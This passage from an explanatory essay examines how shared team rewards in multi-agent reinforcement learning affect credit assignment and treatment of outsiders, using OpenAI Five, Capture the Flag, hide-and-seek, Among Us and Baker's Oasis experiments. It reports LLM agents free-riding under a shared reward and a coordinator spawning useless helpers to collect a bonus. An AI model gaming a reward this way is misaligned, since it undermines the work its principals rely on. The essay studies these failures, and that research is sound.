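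Subtracting the second term doesn't change what an agent should do, because the term doesn't depend on the agent's own action. Any change of action that raises the team's reward by one apple also raises the difference reward by one apple. The subtraction does remove noise, because when a teammate has a lucky day, both terms rise and the luck cancels. In the earlier example, if the teammates' harvests don't depend on which route the agent takes, the agent again needs 32 episodes per route, however large the team is. But computing the second term requires knowing what would have happened otherwise, which takes a simulator or a good model of the world.

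Value decomposition, which researchers developed for deep learning from about 2017, avoids this by learning from data how to split the team's reward among the agents. In its simplest form, each agent has a function that scores its own actions, and training adjusts these functions until their sum predicts the team's reward. Each agent then picks its highest-scoring action. Suppose two agents can each work or rest, and the team earns 0 if both rest, 4 if only the first works, 6 if only the second works and 10 if both work. The scores add up to these rewards exactly if resting scores 0 for both agents and working scores 4 for the first and 6 for the second. Each agent therefore gets its own signal, even though the designer recorded only team totals.

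The method fails when the value of one agent's action depends strongly on what another does. If the team earns 10 when exactly one agent works, and nothing when both work or both rest, the best-fitting sum predicts 5 in all four cases, and neither agent learns anything from it. Later versions replace the sum with a more flexible combination, but they usually still require that a higher score for one agent never lowers the prediction for the team, so they can't represent this case either. Value decomposition also needs a fully cooperative population and access to every agent's learning algorithm, as Radke and colleagues point out, so it is unsuitable for separately owned agents.

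A counterfactual baseline compares an action with what the agent usually does. In the version that Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, a central network, the critic, learns to predict the team's return for any combination of actions. Training holds the teammates' actions fixed and takes the prediction for the agent's action minus the average prediction over all its possible actions, weighted by how often it takes each. Suppose an agent picks half the time, cleans a quarter of the time and stands still a quarter of the time, and the critic predicts team harvests of 12, 14 and 8 for these actions. The baseline is 0.5 × 12 + 0.25 × 14 + 0.25 × 8 = 11.5, so the agent gets +0.5 for picking, +2.5 for cleaning and −3.5 for standing still. The method depends on the accuracy of the critic's predictions, and the agent must have few enough possible actions to average over.

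None of these methods changes whose welfare the reward includes. If G is one team's reward, neither term of the difference reward includes an outsider's losses. In the orchard, the attack on the fifth agent raised the team's total by 3 apples, as much as the new route did, and that gain is just as hard to detect through a shared reward. Better credit assignment would help an agent learn such an attack as readily as it helps an agent learn to clean. This follows from the formulas, but the experiments on credit described here did not test it, because they included no outsiders for a team to harm.

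### Teams of language models

Developers now train teams of language models in much the same way, usually with a single reward for a correct final answer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a 2026 survey, lists free-riding under a shared reward among the recurring failures in this work and treats it as the direct counterpart of the older lazy-agent problem. The survey also lists a failure caused by crude rewards for teamwork. When a bonus depends on how many helpers work in parallel, the coordinating agent may start helpers that do nothing useful.

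*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines laziness in a two-role system for mathematics problems. One role plans and monitors, the other carries out the calculations, and both receive the same credit for the final answer. After training, the calculating role often returned blanks or copied the planner's text. To measure the calculating role's influence, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one step at a time and recorded how much its prediction of the next step changed. That influence rose slightly early in training and then fell almost to zero.

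The laziness coincided with worse results. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, fell from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after. Across seven benchmarks, the trained pair of 7-billion-parameter models averaged 52.0%, while a single model of the same size trained alone averaged 55.1%. The gap was smaller with 14-billion-parameter models, at 57.2% for the pair and 58.1% for the single model.

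Strategic free-riding is an unlikely explanation for the blank or copied replies, because both roles run on the same network under different instructions, so no separate party could profit from shirking. Zhang and colleagues attribute the replies mainly to the training formula, which divides the learning signal by the number of turns in the dialogue. For the same correct answer, each turn counts for a half in a two-turn dialogue and a quarter in a four-turn dialogue. Dialogues with blank or copied replies tend to be shorter, so training favours them.

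Removing the division reduced the laziness but didn't end it. The full remedy also rewards steps that influence later ones and lets the calculating role discard its earlier work and start again. It raised the smaller pair's average to 58.4%. Leaving out the influence reward lowered accuracy on one olympiad benchmark from 52.3% to 45.3%, while restoring the division lowered it to 47.9%. Some of the trouble therefore seems to come from how the system assigns credit. However, influence is an imperfect measure of usefulness, since a misleading message also influences later steps.

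*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses something very close to a difference reward. A Thinker writes reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the answer. The Thinker's raw credit is the team's reward minus the reward the Solver gets when it answers alone. If the Solver would have been right anyway, the Thinker gets no credit, and if the reasoning misled the Solver, the Thinker's credit is negative.

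The gains over a shared reward were small and uneven. In the main comparison, four models improved on MATH500 by 1.0 to 2.2 points, but chance alone can move a score on 500 questions by about 2 points. On AMC23, a much smaller test, one model rose from 42.5% to 52.5% and another fell from 57.5% to 45.0%. Under a different training algorithm, one model scored 84.4% on MATH500 with the new credit method and 87.0% with the shared reward. Li and colleagues ran each setting once, and their method used more computation than the shared reward did, so the results don't show which is better.

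Chen and colleagues have stronger evidence. Their method, C3, returns to the point at which an agent wrote a message, substitutes alternative messages, lets the rest of the team continue from each, and compares the final rewards, so it doesn't need a critic to estimate the outcome. In a team of two agents, four continuations per message ranked the alternatives almost as well as sixteen did. The rank correlation with a separate set of sixteen was 0.69, compared with 0.29 for a critic trained on the same data.

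C3 reached 82.8% on MATH500, against 74.5% for a method that gives every message in a run the same score. Each method had five training runs and the same number of runs per problem. The two tied at 93.4% on GSM8K, a set of easier word problems. The size of C3's advantage may depend on the set-up, which limited answers to 512 tokens (words or parts of words). With a limit of 2,048 tokens and one trained model per method, C3 gained an average of 2.3 points over the untrained model, and a method with a learned critic gained 1.2.

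Even this method has trouble with long chains of agents. Chen and colleagues divided the continuations of each opening message into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the alternatives in the same order. The correlation was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten, where the ranking is practically random. The noise from the sampled continuations roughly doubled between two agents and ten, but the bigger change was in the signal. With ten agents, the choice of opening message made hardly any difference to the final answer. (Length isn't everything, since a workflow with four turns scored 0.46 and a chain of three agents only 0.16.)

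C3 also works only if the record of a run contains everything that affects what happens next. A team that solves a mathematics problem by exchanging text can easily meet this condition. But if a message goes to a person or changes something outside the system, the designer can't restore the earlier situation and try a different message. Exact credit is therefore hardest to obtain for the actions that affect outsiders.

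## Experiments with two opposing teams

Researchers who add outsiders to a team's environment usually make them the opposing team in a game. A well-documented example is OpenAI Five, which trained for ten months through self-play (Berner, Brockman et al., 2021, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes defend bases in opposite corners of a map, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. Heroes grow stronger by gaining gold and experience from killing enemy heroes and small computer-controlled creatures called creeps. Five copies of one neural network played a team's five heroes, and in April 2019 they beat the reigning world champions 2–0.

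### What OpenAI Five's reward paid for

Winning earned every hero on the team 5 points, and destroying enemy buildings also earned points for the whole team. Most other rewards went to individual heroes. A hero gained 0.006 points per unit of gold and 0.002 per unit of experience, and lost 1 point when it died. The designers deducted 0.6 points for killing an enemy hero because the gold and experience from a kill already earned so many points.

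A setting called team spirit, written τ, then determined how far the heroes shared these rewards. If ρ is a hero's individual reward and mean(ρ) is the mean over its team, the hero received

r = (1 − τ)ρ + τ · mean(ρ).

The designers also subtracted the enemies' average reward from each hero's reward. At τ = 0.8, the weights are therefore 0.2 + 0.8/5 = 0.36 on the hero's own reward, 0.8/5 = 0.16 on each teammate's, and −1/5 = −0.2 on each enemy's, so a hero benefits more when an enemy loses a point than when a teammate gains one. At τ = 1, the weights are 0.2 for the hero and each teammate and −0.2 for each enemy, so the hero benefits equally in both cases.

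The weight on each enemy is −0.2 whatever the value of team spirit, τ. At τ = 0, a hero gets no reward for its teammates' gold but still gains 0.2 points for every point an enemy loses. The reward for winning doesn't depend on τ either, since all five heroes receive the same 5 points before any sharing. Setting τ to zero therefore doesn't produce the selfish agents of the earlier sections, who give everyone else a weight of zero.

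Berner and colleagues justify the subtraction by pointing out that only one team can win, so whatever benefits one team hurts the other. That is true of winning but not of collecting gold. If all ten heroes stayed in their own half of the map and earned 3 points each from creeps, the subtraction would reduce every hero's score from 3 to 0, removing any benefit from a truce.

Sharing still affects how much a hero will sacrifice for an attack. Suppose a kill brings the killer 300 gold and 300 experience, worth 1.8 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 1.8 points after the deduction, and the victim loses 1 point. A teammate can make the kill possible, but only by giving up gold it would otherwise have collected. At τ = 0.8, the kill is worth 0.16 × 1.8 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.488 points to the teammate, and each unit of gold it gives up reduces its reward by 0.36 × 0.006 = 0.00216 points, so it breaks even at 226 gold. The table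 gives the same calculation for other values of τ, ignoring the effects of the kill on health and on the chance of winning.

| Team spirit τ | Weight on own reward | Weight on each teammate | Weight on each enemy | Gold a hero would give up for a teammate's kill | The same with enemies at zero weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.2 | 33 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 | −0.2 | 68 | 24 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 | −0.2 | 226 | 133 |
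| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 467 | 300 |

With full sharing, the hero is willing to give up fourteen times as much as it is with no sharing. Most of that increase would remain if the enemies had zero weight, which fits the earlier argument that sharing removes the incentive to free-ride on attacks. But the last column would be the same if the teammate earned its 1.8 points from creeps and harmed no other hero. Sharing makes a hero more willing to help its teammates with anything that earns points, which in Dota 2 includes killing enemies.

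### What OpenAI Five's tests measured

The main training run started with a team spirit of 0.3 and ended at 1.0. Berner and colleagues kept it low at first so that each hero got a clearer signal about its own actions. In a second run, called Rerun, they trained a new network from scratch and raised team spirit from 0.3 to 0.8 after about two weeks. Rerun's team spirit never reached 1.0, and it won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

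The paper's appendix compares different levels of team spirit early in training, using a skill rating on which random play scores 0 and the version that beat the world champions scores 254. Agents with no team spirit were the fastest to reach ratings up to about 125, while agents with a setting of 0.5 were the fastest to reach 150 and 175. Berner and colleagues expected 1.0 to be best later on, but the comparison stopped well before that stage. It also measured only how quickly the agents became skilled, not how often they attacked or how much they would give up to do so.

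The paper describes playing style informally. Early in training, the heroes preferred large group fights to collecting resources, which won games in under 20 minutes when it worked but could lead to slow losses of more than 45 minutes when it didn't. Later they still fought in large groups, but avoided fights and gathered resources when they were behind. Team spirit rose over the same ten months, so there is no obvious sign that more sharing made the agents fight more indiscriminately. But the agents' skill and the game itself also changed, and Berner and colleagues warn that playing style is hard to analyse rigorously and that the detailed rewards probably influenced it.

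Agents also learned to fight without those detailed rewards. In a smaller run, Berner and colleagues rewarded the agents only for the result of the game. The agents learned more slowly, but they eventually beat a hand-written program consistently and coordinated fights towards the end of the game.

For a short period, OpenAI's designers picked one of four team-spirit values at random for each game and let the network observe the value. They hoped this would produce some very selfless games and some very selfish ones, but soon decided that it wasn't helping and turned it off. Comparing how the heroes behaved at the different values would have been more informative, but the paper doesn't do this. Even that comparison would have kept the weight on every enemy at −0.2.

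### Capture the Flag, with and against humans

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) let the sizes of the rewards evolve. Their agents played Capture the Flag in a modified version of the shooting game Quake III Arena. Each team tries to carry the other's flag back to its own base as often as it can in five minutes. Tagging an opponent sends it back to its base and makes it drop any flag it is carrying.

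Jaderberg and colleagues trained thirty agents together in games of two against two. In a comparison run, agents rewarded only for the final result learned nothing, so the researchers gave each agent its own point values for 13 events. An agent could earn points when it or a teammate captured, picked up or returned a flag, but it could earn tagging points only for opponents it tagged itself.

The point values changed by a process resembling natural selection. Weaker agents copied the networks and point values of stronger ones, and the copied values sometimes went up or down by 20%. An agent counted as stronger if a team of its copies was likely to win. During training, the relative weight on tagging an opponent and the penalty when opponents captured a flag both doubled.

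This suggests that agents won more often when they put more weight on tagging. It provides little evidence about where their hostility came from, because the designers gave tagging a positive point value from the start. Changing a value by 20% can't change its sign, so selection could never have made agents lose points for tagging.

Jaderberg and colleagues then ran a tournament with 40 people who had experience of such games. The players joined randomly mixed teams of humans and agents without being told which was which, and they weren't allowed to communicate. A pair of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans. Humans beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a partner, and even then their estimated chance of winning was 5%. Two professional games testers, who could talk to each other, practised against one pair of agents for twelve hours and still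 won only a quarter of their games. (On a single fixed map they did find a way to win consistently, by working out the agents' preferred routes and avoiding them.)

DeepMind (2019) also reported a survey in which participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players. The agents had never played with humans in training, so unfamiliarity alone did not stop them from cooperating. They helped or worked against a person depending on which team the person was on. However, the rules allowed players to tag only opponents, so the tournament couldn't test whether an agent would tag a human teammate if it could.

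Counting tags would not have been a good measure of hostility either, because the agents were better at tagging. They hit 80% of the time, compared with 48% for humans, and took about 258 milliseconds to respond to an opponent coming into view, compared with 559 for humans. When Jaderberg and colleagues lowered the agents' accuracy to roughly the human level, the agents still won more often than humans did.

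In another test, two copies of an agent had to collect flags on an unfamiliar map with no other players. The best agents from the full game scored 37 flags per match, and agents trained specifically for this task scored 44. The agents could clearly work together without opponents, but the test could not show whether they would harm players outside their team, because there were none. A more useful version would have left two players on the map who could be tagged but neither threatened the agents' flag nor reduced their score.

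### Hide-and-seek and the exclusion of opponents

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), the agents harm the other team mostly by shutting it out. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. At each step, every hider receives +1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. This sharing is stricter than a sum or mean, since one visible hider gives every hider −1. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers can't move and neither team receives a reward.

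At first, the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders had learned to build shelters from boxes and lock them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb in. The hiders then learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there. The seekers could not move the ramps back, because only the team that locks an object can unlock it. After 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to ride on top of boxes to reach the shelters, and the hiders responded by locking every box before they built anything.

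Baker and colleagues recorded how far the agents moved the boxes and ramps and how many they locked. Teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. Larger teams therefore did more to deprive the seekers of tools, although each member locked fewer boxes on average than a hider playing alone.

The same paper has evidence that none of this required a shared reward. When Baker and colleagues trained one hider against one seeker, with no teammates to share a reward, all six stages still appeared. The hiders' incentive to shut the seeker out and take away its tools came from the rules of the game. In an open space without walls, however, teams reached four stages and lone agents reached only two. But adding a teammate also adds another agent that can act, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing.

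Harm was more direct in a variant where seekers collected food. Each of the 50 pellets they collected gave every seeker 3 points and took 3 from every hider. Apart from a penalty for going near the walls, nothing else affected the hiders' reward. While the seekers still couldn't move, two hiders pushed them into a corner and a third fetched a box to help wall them in. This surprised Baker and colleagues, who had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. The strategy fits the reward, because the hiders gained only by reducing what the seekers ate, whether they did so by protecting the food or by imprisoning the seekers.

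### Finding a hidden opponent

Language models can also be trained on a reward shared by a team. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of Among Us, a game in which most players are crewmates and one is secretly an imposter. The crewmates complete tasks while the imposter tries to kill them. When a player reports a body, everyone discusses what happened and votes on whom to eject. All crewmates receive +1 if they finish the tasks or eject the imposter, and −1 if they no longer outnumber the imposter.

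Here an agent has to work out who the opponent is. A crewmate that persuades the others to eject an innocent player brings its own team closer to defeat. Because a single reward at the end gives little information about which messages helped, Sarkar and colleagues added a reward for individual messages. Before the discussion and after each message, they asked every crewmate whom it would vote for. A message earned a reward if it made the other crewmates more confident about the true imposter's identity.

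The trained crewmates accused suspects directly and offered evidence. They won about twice as often as models trained with standard reinforcement learning, and more than three times as often as untrained models over four times their size. The extra reward favours accurate accusations over indiscriminate ones, so it is safer for innocent players than a reward for getting somebody ejected. But every game contains an imposter, so the crewmates never learn what to do when there isn't one. A round with only crewmates would test whether they still look for somebody to accuse.

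### The missing control

In all four games, the agents attack, obstruct or eject other players because doing so raises their reward. These results are good evidence that agents with a shared reward can coordinate against an opponent, sometimes in ways their designers didn't foresee. But they aren't evidence that sharing a reward within a team causes hostility towards agents outside it, since hiders without teammates also shut out their opponents.

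These experiments lack a control in which the same agents gain nothing by harming the other side. In Dota 2, researchers could train one network with a team spirit of 0 and another with a team spirit of 1 until both reach the same level of skill. They would then change the game so that the other five heroes are harmless, killing them yields no gold or experience, and their rewards and losses no longer affect the team's. Each network's heroes could still attack, but each attack would take time they could spend collecting gold.

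If both networks attacked equally often, their training against opponents would be enough to explain the attacks. If the network trained with full sharing attacked more, sharing would have contributed, though perhaps only by giving that network more practice at group fights. Continuing to train both networks under the new reward would help distinguish the routes to harm described earlier.

Even this experiment would start with agents that had learned to play by fighting. Testing whether shared rewards alone produce hostility requires agents trained from scratch in a world with no built-in opponent.

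## Experiments where teams share a world without having to fight

Radke, Larson and Brecht came close to running such a test. They trained agents from scratch in a population of several teams whose members played the prisoner's dilemma in pairs, and no team had to lose for another to gain. In a later study they also trained selfish agents in the same population, so we can compare how the two kinds of agent treat outsiders.

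### What a team gains by defecting on outsiders

Suppose an agent can't see which team its partner belongs to and knows only the probability ν that the partner is a teammate. Radke and colleagues work out when such an agent should cooperate. If the partner is a teammate, the two share their rewards equally, so cooperating is better by (b − c)/2 whatever the teammate does, as in the two-player example at the start. If the partner is an outsider, cooperating is worse by c whatever the outsider does. On average, cooperating pays when

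ν(b − c)/2 ≥ (1 − ν)c.

Multiplying both sides by 2 and collecting the terms in ν gives ν(b + c) ≥ 2c, or

ν ≥ 2c/(b + c).

With c = 1, the agent needs a two-thirds chance of meeting a teammate when b = 2, a one-third chance when b = 5, and about an 18% chance when b = 10.

In the experiments, however, the only input to an agent's network was the label of its partner's team. With a known outsider, ν is zero, so cooperating always lowers the team's reward by c. The outsider can't reciprocate later, because agents never saw their partner's identity or action. The policy that earns a team the most reward is therefore to cooperate with every teammate and defect on every outsider.

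Radke and colleagues divided 30 agents into equal teams in six ways, from two teams of fifteen to fifteen teams of two. A partner was equally likely to come from any team, so ν was 0.2 with five teams of six. In that arrangement, the agents learned almost at once to cooperate with teammates, and came to cooperate with outsiders at b = 5 but not at b = 2. All six arrangements gave similar results at b = 5 and b = 10, with the population earning about as much as a single team of 30.

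The later study used 25 agents in five teams of five and added a comparison with selfish and collective rewards. With b = 5, c = 1 and ν = 0.2, Radke and colleagues found that selfish agents immediately learned to defect against everybody, while agents trained on the collective return cooperated with everybody. Team-rewarded agents cooperated with their teammates, and almost all of them also cooperated with outsiders. Outsiders therefore did better among team-rewarded agents than among selfish ones in the same game and with the same learning method.

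The result also held in some less favourable settings. Radke and colleagues kept b at 5 and combined three values of ν (0.06, 0.2 and 0.5) with three costs (1, 2 and 3). According to their threshold, defecting is advantageous in eight of the nine combinations, but team-rewarded agents learned to cooperate in five.

These agents couldn't attack, so the worst they could do to an outsider was to withhold help. The experiments are good evidence that a team reward doesn't have to make agents less helpful to outsiders than selfish training does, but they can't show what the same agents would do if they could take something from an outsider by force.

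Unexpectedly, when c was 1 and agents put a weight of 0.2 on their own reward, they cooperated more if the remaining 0.8 went to their team than if it went to the whole population. This may be because an agent can be part of a very large welfare sum and still count for too little to receive help. Cooperating lowers the agent's own weighted reward by 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. If the 0.8 goes to the whole population, cooperating raises the mean of all 25 agents by 4/25, which adds only 0.8 × 0.16 = 0.128, so the agent does better by defecting, even against a teammate. If the 0.8 goes to the team, cooperating with a teammate adds 0.8 × 4/5 = 0.64, well above the 0.2 lost.

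### Why the agents helped outsiders anyway

Radke and colleagues suggest that agents cooperated with outsiders both because shared rewards vary less and because games with teammates give a strong signal in favour of cooperating, with the two effects working together. They did not test either idea separately, but their settings allow a rough check.

The signal from teammates does grow with b. Cooperating with a teammate raises the team's total by b − c, while defecting on an outsider saves the team c. At b = 2 and c = 1, each is worth 1. At b = 5, cooperating with a teammate is worth 4, while defecting on an outsider is still worth 1. The agent's network has a separate input for each team, but all the inputs feed the same later layers, so training on games with teammates can also change how the agent responds to outsiders.

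In the extreme case, the agent ignores labels and learns a single response to everybody. Cooperating then changes the team's total by an average of ν(b − c) − (1 − ν)c = νb − c, which gives the lower threshold of c/b mentioned earlier. The table shows this average change for the 30-agent study, with c = 1.

| Teams | Chance of meeting a teammate | b = 2 | b = 5 | b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 15 | 1/2 | 0 | 1.5 | 4 |
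| 3 of 10 | 1/3 | −0.33 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| 5 of 6 | 1/5 | −0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 of 5 | 1/6 | −0.67 | −0.17 | 0.67 |
| 10 of 3 | 1/10 | −0.8 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 15 of 2 | 1/15 | −0.87 | −0.67 | −0.33 |

Blurring the labels accounts for much of the pattern. No number in the b = 2 column is positive, while most in the b = 10 column are. With five teams of six and b = 5, the two pressures cancel exactly, so an agent that ignored labels would have no reason to prefer either action. But something else must have helped, because the agents also cooperated in the four settings at b = 5 and b = 10 where the average change is negative. In the 25-agent study, agents learned to cooperate in five of the nine settings, though the average change is zero or positive in only three.

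Lower variance is a doubtful explanation. Averaging over a team makes the reward vary less, but it shrinks the effect of the agent's own action even more. Suppose everyone cooperates half the time and plays once per episode. At b = 5, a selfish agent needs about 50 trials of each action before the saving from defecting reaches twice its standard error, while a member of a team of six needs about 310. At b = 2, the team member needs only about 60, because its teammates' games add less random variation. Noise could therefore explain why team-rewarded agents were slower to learn that defecting on outsiders earns more reward, especially when b is large. Radke and colleagues later analysed this fading signal in their theoretical work on team size. Still, 310 trials is very few in a run of a million episodes.

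The agents' stored experience may have helped sustain cooperation. Each agent saved its past games and trained on random samples of 32. As the population became more cooperative, every team's reward rose, and each agent was also cooperating more in those later games. A sample that mixed early and late games would therefore show higher rewards when the agent cooperated with outsiders, even though its own cooperation didn't cause them. This misleading correlation would be stronger at a larger b. This explanation is a conjecture. The selfish agents trained the same way and defected at once, so stored experience could have sustained cooperation only in combination with the weak signal from a team reward.

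On any of these accounts, the agents helped outsiders because they misjudged what helping was worth to their team. A learner that accurately estimated the effect of its own actions would defect on outsiders in every setting. The experiment on graded kinship by Rosseau and colleagues supports this, since agents cooperated mainly with partners whose weight exceeded c/b. The researchers calculated each reward only from the game just played, so chance results in other games could not affect it. Each agent also kept a separate table entry for every opponent, so what it learned about close relatives could not change how it treated strangers.

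The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered. In another experiment by Rosseau and colleagues, each agent used a single policy for all its neighbours in a network. Cooperation was more common when most neighbours were relatives, as the calculation for unknown partners predicts. But some agents cooperated even when they were rewarded only for their own results, so a clear reward signal doesn't guarantee the behaviour that earns the most reward.

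Better methods of credit assignment would probably make Radke's agents less generous. To check, an experimenter could repeat the b = 5 case but reward each agent only for its own game, including its partner's payoff if the partner is a teammate. This leaves the incentives unchanged and removes the noise from other games. If cooperation with outsiders disappears, that cooperation was a learning error. Stronger learners might still cooperate with outsiders if they could remember how a partner behaved and respond to it. Radke's agents couldn't, so they would have helped a team that always defected as readily as one that always cooperated.

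### Sharing rewards at random

Baker's method, randomised uncertain social preferences, gives agents a reason to watch how others behave. At the start of each training episode, Baker divides the agents into random groups. Five agents might form a group of three and a pair, for example, or five groups of one. He then draws a random weight between 0 and 1 for each agent to place on its own reward and on the reward of each other member of its group, and rescales each agent's weights so that they add up to 1. An agent that draws 0.8 for itself, 0.6 for one partner and 0.2 for another receives 0.5 of its own reward, 0.375 of the first partner's and 0.125 of the second's. Agents place zero weight on the rewards of those outside their group.

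Baker adds random noise to each agent's observations of these weights, and the amount of noise varies from agent to agent. One agent may know that its partner shares its reward while the partner has to infer this from the agent's behavior. For the tests, Baker removes both the sharing and the noise, so each agent receives only its own reward and can see that nobody shares.

He first tried this in a two-player repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperating costs 2 and gives the partner 4. Training episodes lasted ten rounds on average, and the agents could remember earlier rounds. Selfishly trained agents always defected. Agents trained with Baker's method mostly cooperated with each other, but defected more often against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated. They had learned reciprocity, even though no agent's reward during the test included another agent's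 reward.

Cooperation depended on the agents having different information. When Baker gave both agents the same noisy view of the weights, they learned to defect all the time. When their views were different but equally noisy, they cooperated, though they often kept cooperating with a program that exploited them.

Baker also varied how evenly the agents shared. He counted a policy as reciprocal if it defected at least one more time against the defecting program than against the cooperating one. With nearly equal sharing and no noise, reciprocity never emerged, probably because the agent could decide whether to cooperate from the weights alone. A partner counted either as much as the agent itself or not at all, so the agent didn't need to pay attention to what the partner did.

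An ordinary team reward with visible team labels has the same two features. An agent trained on it has little reason to learn to tell friendly outsiders from unfriendly ones, so a friendly outsider can't earn better treatment. Adding noise allowed reciprocity to develop even when sharing was nearly equal. This suggests that designers could keep equal rewards and vary what agents know about their teams, although Baker showed the effect of noise only in a two-player game.

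### Reputation with and without shared rewards

Agents can also treat an outsider well because of how it has treated others. Baker tested this with three agents that took turns playing and watched each other's games. In one test, an agent sat out until the last round and then played another agent it had only observed. It usually cooperated if that player had always cooperated with others and defected if that player had always defected. Agents trained selfishly, or with random sharing but no noise, never learned to do this. A longer test, in which agents had to keep track of two others over several rounds, gave less reliable results.

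Baker's agents could recognise individuals, whereas players in the models mentioned earlier judge outsiders by their group's reputation. *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation* (2012) shows how such a model can sustain favouritism towards a player's own group without any team reward.

Learning agents can show the same favouritism. In *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) trained 45 agents in a majority group and five in a minority group. In each game, a donor could give up 1 unit of reward to give a recipient 10. The donor saw whether the recipient belonged to its own group and whether the recipient's reputation was good or bad. A fixed rule then updated the donor's reputation. No agent received a share of another's reward.

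The outcome depended on the rule for assigning reputations. Under stern judging, a donor earns a good reputation by helping recipients with a good reputation or refusing those with a bad one, and a bad reputation by doing the opposite. When this rule applied to everyone, the agents learned to cooperate at high levels, and both groups benefited. Smit and Santos then kept stern judging for games within a group, but judged games between groups by a simpler rule, under which helping is always good and refusing is always bad. Cooperation was still fair in some populations, but often it benefited only the majority.

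We therefore cannot conclude that a team reward caused favouritism between labelled groups just because the favouritism exists, because selfish learners can also develop it if the way they judge one another depends on group membership.

### Three agents and food for two

In the experiments described so far, mistreating an outsider meant refusing to help it. Baker's last two games are about forming alliances, and in one of them the agents can kill.

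In Prisoner's Buddy, each player chooses another player or sits out. Two players who choose each other get 2 points each. A player whose choice isn't returned loses 2, and the player they chose gets 1. If Alice and Bob are a pair and Alice switches to Eve, who also chooses her, Alice gets 2 from the new pair and 1 because Bob still chose her, while Bob loses 2. Alice gains by leaving, but if everyone does this, the population can't form lasting pairs.

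Five selfishly trained agents formed no pairs and earned nothing, while agents trained with Baker's method formed pairs that often lasted almost the whole episode. With five agents, at least one is always left without a partner, but nobody has to harm it. Pairs were more stable when training divided the agents into separate groups than when everyone shared some reward with everyone else. Training with outsiders seems to have helped the agents form exclusive alliances.

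In Oasis, an alliance can gain by attacking the agent it leaves out. Three agents live in a simulated physical space with one source of food. Each starts with 20 units of health and loses one per step. The food restores between 2.1 and 2.7 units per step in total, so it can keep two agents alive but not three. An attack takes 5 units of health from its target. An agent earns 1 point for every step it survives. When it dies, it loses 100 points and must wait at the edge of the area for 100 steps before returning.

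If the food provides 2.4 units per step and three agents share it equally, each loses 0.2 units per step and starves after about 100 steps. If one agent is dead or kept away, the other two each receive 1.2 units per step, which is more than they need, so two agents can survive by repeatedly excluding the third. But if Bob is injured in the fight and Eve later returns with full health, Alice may do better for a while by turning on Bob.

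Selfishly trained agents didn't solve this problem. They died often, and the deaths were spread fairly evenly among the three. Agents trained with Baker's method died less often and earned more on average, but the deaths fell increasingly on one agent. At the highest noise level, a single agent accounted for up to 90% of the deaths in an episode. Two agents had evidently learned to work together to keep the third away from the food for most of the episode. They did this in tests where nobody shared rewards.

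Baker also trained fixed teams of two against one. The pair consistently controlled the food and earned more than his other agents did. This is the clearest case here of a team reward being followed by harm to an outsider, and the harm benefited the team. The pair gained from the lone agent's absence because that agent would otherwise have eaten food they needed, even though it had no negative weight in their reward.

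The selfish agents also competed for the food, and all three kept dying. Sharing rewards in training seems to have taught the agents to choose an ally and stay with it, which reduced the total number of deaths but concentrated them on one victim. If that victim suffers 90% of the deaths and a selfish agent one third, the victim dies more often than a selfish agent unless the total falls by at least 63%. A designer who looked only at mean reward would see an improvement whether or not the victim died more often.

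The agents didn't share rewards in the tests, so the alliance might have been a habit left over from training. But each ally also had a selfish reason to cooperate, because two agents can defend the food better than one. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter could give the trained agents enough food for three. Excluding the third agent would then only waste time, so continued attacks would point to habit.

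### Contested food and gains from trade

The two sets of results may differ because a team can gain from an outsider's loss in Oasis but not in the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting against an outsider saves the team only the cost of cooperating, which stays the same when the benefit rises from 2 to 10. If that cost is small, an agent that learns imprecisely can easily miss the saving while it learns that cooperating with teammates brings a high reward. In Oasis, excluding outsiders brings a large gain that an agent can hardly miss, because survival depends on it.

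Repeated trade can also give an accurate learner a reason to treat outsiders well, as in the orchard example. Baker's agents learned this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Radke's agents had no such reason, because outsiders could not recognise them or respond to their past actions.

Competition for food doesn't have to lead to exclusion. Baker also tested his method in Harvest, an orchard game in which apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby and stop growing back if agents pick too many. Agents trained with random sharing achieved high collective returns, while selfishly trained agents did not. The collective return doesn't show how evenly the agents divided the harvest, so one agent may still have been excluded. The agents want the same apples, but there are enough for everyone if they all limit their picking. In Oasis, restraint doesn't help because the food can never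 support all three agents.

This explanation fits the results, but no single experiment here tested it. Radke's agents had no memory and couldn't attack, while Baker's had memory and could attack. The rewards and learning methods also differed. The simplest test would be to train selfish agents and fixed teams in Oasis with different amounts of food. If scarcity is the cause, teams should stop excluding the third agent once there is enough food for three. Baker varied the food between episodes but never provided that much.

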